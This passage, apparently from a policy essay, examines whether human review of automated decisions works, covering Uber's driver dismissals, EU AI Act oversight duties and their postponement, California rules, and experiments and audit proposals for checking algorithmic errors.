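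The court held that three of the four dismissals were solely automated. Uber's risk team worked in Krakow, and nobody had spoken to those three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber could not show the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The ruling overturned a lower court's finding on this point, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where a lawyer who assisted the drivers works. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before the dismissal, and the court accepted that a person had been involved in that decision.

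The court therefore gave less weight to written protocols and two reviewers than to a single conversation with the driver. An interview can reveal facts the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a suspicious detour, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change the outcome. The court also noted that there were no examples or figures showing how often the team had contacted a suspended driver and based its decision on the conversation. Such figures would be better evidence, especially if they included how often the team reinstated someone.

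Uber had to show what its reviewers did, so its lack of evidence counted against it. Patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to obtain internal documents on a similar question. The drivers who won in Amsterdam still did not immediately get the information they had requested about the decisions. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that a court later found Uber had failed to comply, which led to €584,000 in penalty payments.

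In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a far larger fine, almost €825 million, on Uber for blocking drivers with no human involvement. The fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French privacy regulator.

Uber plans to appeal and denies that it ever automated permanent removals. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the case also covers temporary suspensions and other years between 2018 and 2022. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, so its size is a poor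 measure of the harm to drivers.

A fine of that size could make genuine review cheaper than pretending to review, but it came six years after the first complaint. It also doesn't compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a separate claim for them.

Some automated decisions happen too fast for meaningful human review. In a collective action described in papers from Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary, the group WIE International argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. A person has time to review a dismissal but would have only seconds to approve each ride offer. If the group wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it allocates work, because people hired to approve the offers would almost certainly be reviewing them in name only.

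### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act is meant to make review possible before a dispute arises. Its high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, help decide dismissals, score borrowers or assist judges and arbitrators. Article 14 requires developers to let overseers see a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 makes the employer, bank or other user responsible for choosing suitable overseers.

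Companies were due to comply with most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The postponement could last much longer for some systems. A developer that puts a hiring tool on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy a new copy in 2029 that was never designed to meet Article 14. The exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the tool easier to check.

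The 2026 changes also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products already covered by equally protective safety rules.

### California's clinicians and the bills on employment

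SB 1120 is narrower and more specific than the European rules. Software may approve care but may not deny, delay or change it on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or other clinician competent in the relevant field must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a clinician for denials.

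Cigna's batch denials could not have met this standard. But SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would need records of what the clinician opened, and for how long, to tell whether the clinician reviewed a case quickly or signed off without reviewing it.

American states have been slower to require a human decision in employment. In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The governor vetoed it that October as too broad, and supporters proposed a new version in 2026. Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use it, but does not require a person to decide. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered people an appeal with human review where technically feasible, but legislators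 postponed it before it took effect.

California's privacy regulator has come closest to defining genuine human review of workplace decisions. Its rules, which businesses have until January 2027 to meet, apply to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as hiring and dismissal. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer whose managers meet all three conditions avoids the rules' extra duties, which gives it some incentive to make the review genuine, but also an incentive to claim that it is when it isn't.

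### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found three common approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. Green argues that all three depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which they have mostly failed to do in experiments.

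The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. Suppose a benefits office is considering software that wrongly refuses one claim in ten. Without a reviewer, the office would probably reject the software because of its error rate. If the law lets the office add a reviewer, it may buy the software, assuming she will catch the mistakes. If she catches one mistake in ten, 9% of claims are still wrongly refused. The office and the vendor can then blame her for each mistake she missed.

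Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. Before buying the software, the office in the example would have to test whether its staff can catch wrong refusals. The proposal would also have helped with Uber's protocols, which described a review the company could not show was happening.

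### What experiments on overseers found

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which is one purpose of the AI Act's oversight duties. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

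The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory AI systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants had their own biases. Improving the AI therefore did more good than relying on people to correct it. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

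Discrimination is especially hard to notice from individual cases. Suppose an AI recommends 50% of male applicants and 40% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each will typically see five men and four women recommended, which doesn't look like discrimination. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 400 applicants of each sex. Even an attentive recruiter would probably miss it, but an auditor with the company's records could find it in an afternoon.

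The experiment is weaker evidence about errors visible in a single file, such as a misread diagnosis. There is also still little research comparing the fairness of people, AI and the two together in real hiring (Kaya and Bogers, 2026).

### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Defenders of oversight reply that most reviewers fail because organisations give them an impossible job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, build on a theory by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met. Each was missing in at least one of the earlier cases:

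| What the overseer needs | A reviewer who lacked it | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Zillow's analysts, whose prices the system reportedly overrode | Authority, under Article 26 |
| Enough knowledge to spot an error | Doctronic's doctors, who saw only what the AI had gathered | The patient's own history, under SB 1120 |
| Enough time and attention to use their judgement | Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per denial | No minimum time |
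| A reason to do the job properly | naviHealth's case managers, who reportedly risked dismissal for missing targets | "Support", under Article 26, but no explicit protection for disagreeing |

The best evidence for this reply comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A software fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which they could use to question the score.

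That result rules out the strongest reading of Green's argument, that people can't oversee algorithms at all. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also rejected most of the software's extra-high-risk warnings and prevented hundreds of false alarms. But neither study varied the four conditions one at a time, so neither shows how much authority, time or protection from punishment would help a reviewer who lacks them. The pathology experiment suggests that extra time alone may not help much.

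In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, twelve participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or just under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look at borderline grades or at the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. The workshops were meant to help design better software for overseers and did not measure whether these strategies caught more errors.

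A regulator could test review conditions by planting errors in cases. If reviewers with ten minutes per case caught far more of the errors than reviewers with two, the regulator could set a minimum review time. Otherwise, requiring more time would raise costs and do little to protect people.

### Liability, audits, published error rates and appeals

Lawmakers could instead regulate the results and let each organisation decide how to achieve them. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials a year, of which 500 are wrong, and each wrong denial costs the patient $1,000. Reviewing every denial properly, at 20 minutes each, would take about 3,300 hours.

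Appeals correct individual mistakes only if patients file them. If patients appeal 18% of 500 wrong denials, the share appealed for nursing facilities in the 2026 federal data, and win every time, the insurer corrects 90 and leaves 410. At the 0.2% appeal rate alleged in the UnitedHealth case, it corrects one.

Audits measure the mistakes that nobody appeals. Independent clinicians could examine 400 random denials in about 133 hours. Finding the expected 20 errors would put the insurer's error rate at roughly 3% to 7%. The audit would find few of the 500 patients, but it would show whether the system needs fixing.

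Published error rates let customers and regulators compare insurers. Their reliability depends on the method used, as Doctronic's 97% agreement rate illustrates, so someone outside the insurer should choose the sample and define what counts as an error.

Liability gives the insurer a reason to reduce errors in the cheapest way. But if it pays only the 90 patients who win their appeals, mistakes that cost patients $500,000 cost the insurer $90,000, so it would not spend $200,000 to prevent them all.

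Combining audits with liability would largely solve this problem. A regulator could estimate the total number of wrong denials from the audit sample and charge the insurer for all of them. Medicare already recovers overpayments from doctors and hospitals this way. The insurer would dispute the estimate, since the bill would be $300,000 at an error rate of 3% and $700,000 at 7%, but a larger sample would narrow the range.

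Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. The law covers tools that replace human discretion or substantially assist it, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its managers make the decisions. Companies can try to avoid Article 22 in a similar way.

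None of the statistical methods would get a wrongly dismissed driver their job back, so people still need someone who can hear their case. Human review is also more useful on appeal than as sign-off on every decision. When the furniture shop's manager caught half of the AI's errors, signing off on every refund removed a net six errors per 1,000. If half of the appealed decisions are wrong, an equally good reviewer would remove a net 240 errors per 1,000 appeals. A reviewer can help only those who appeal, so the refusal letter should let people appeal in one step, without first working out what the software got wrong.
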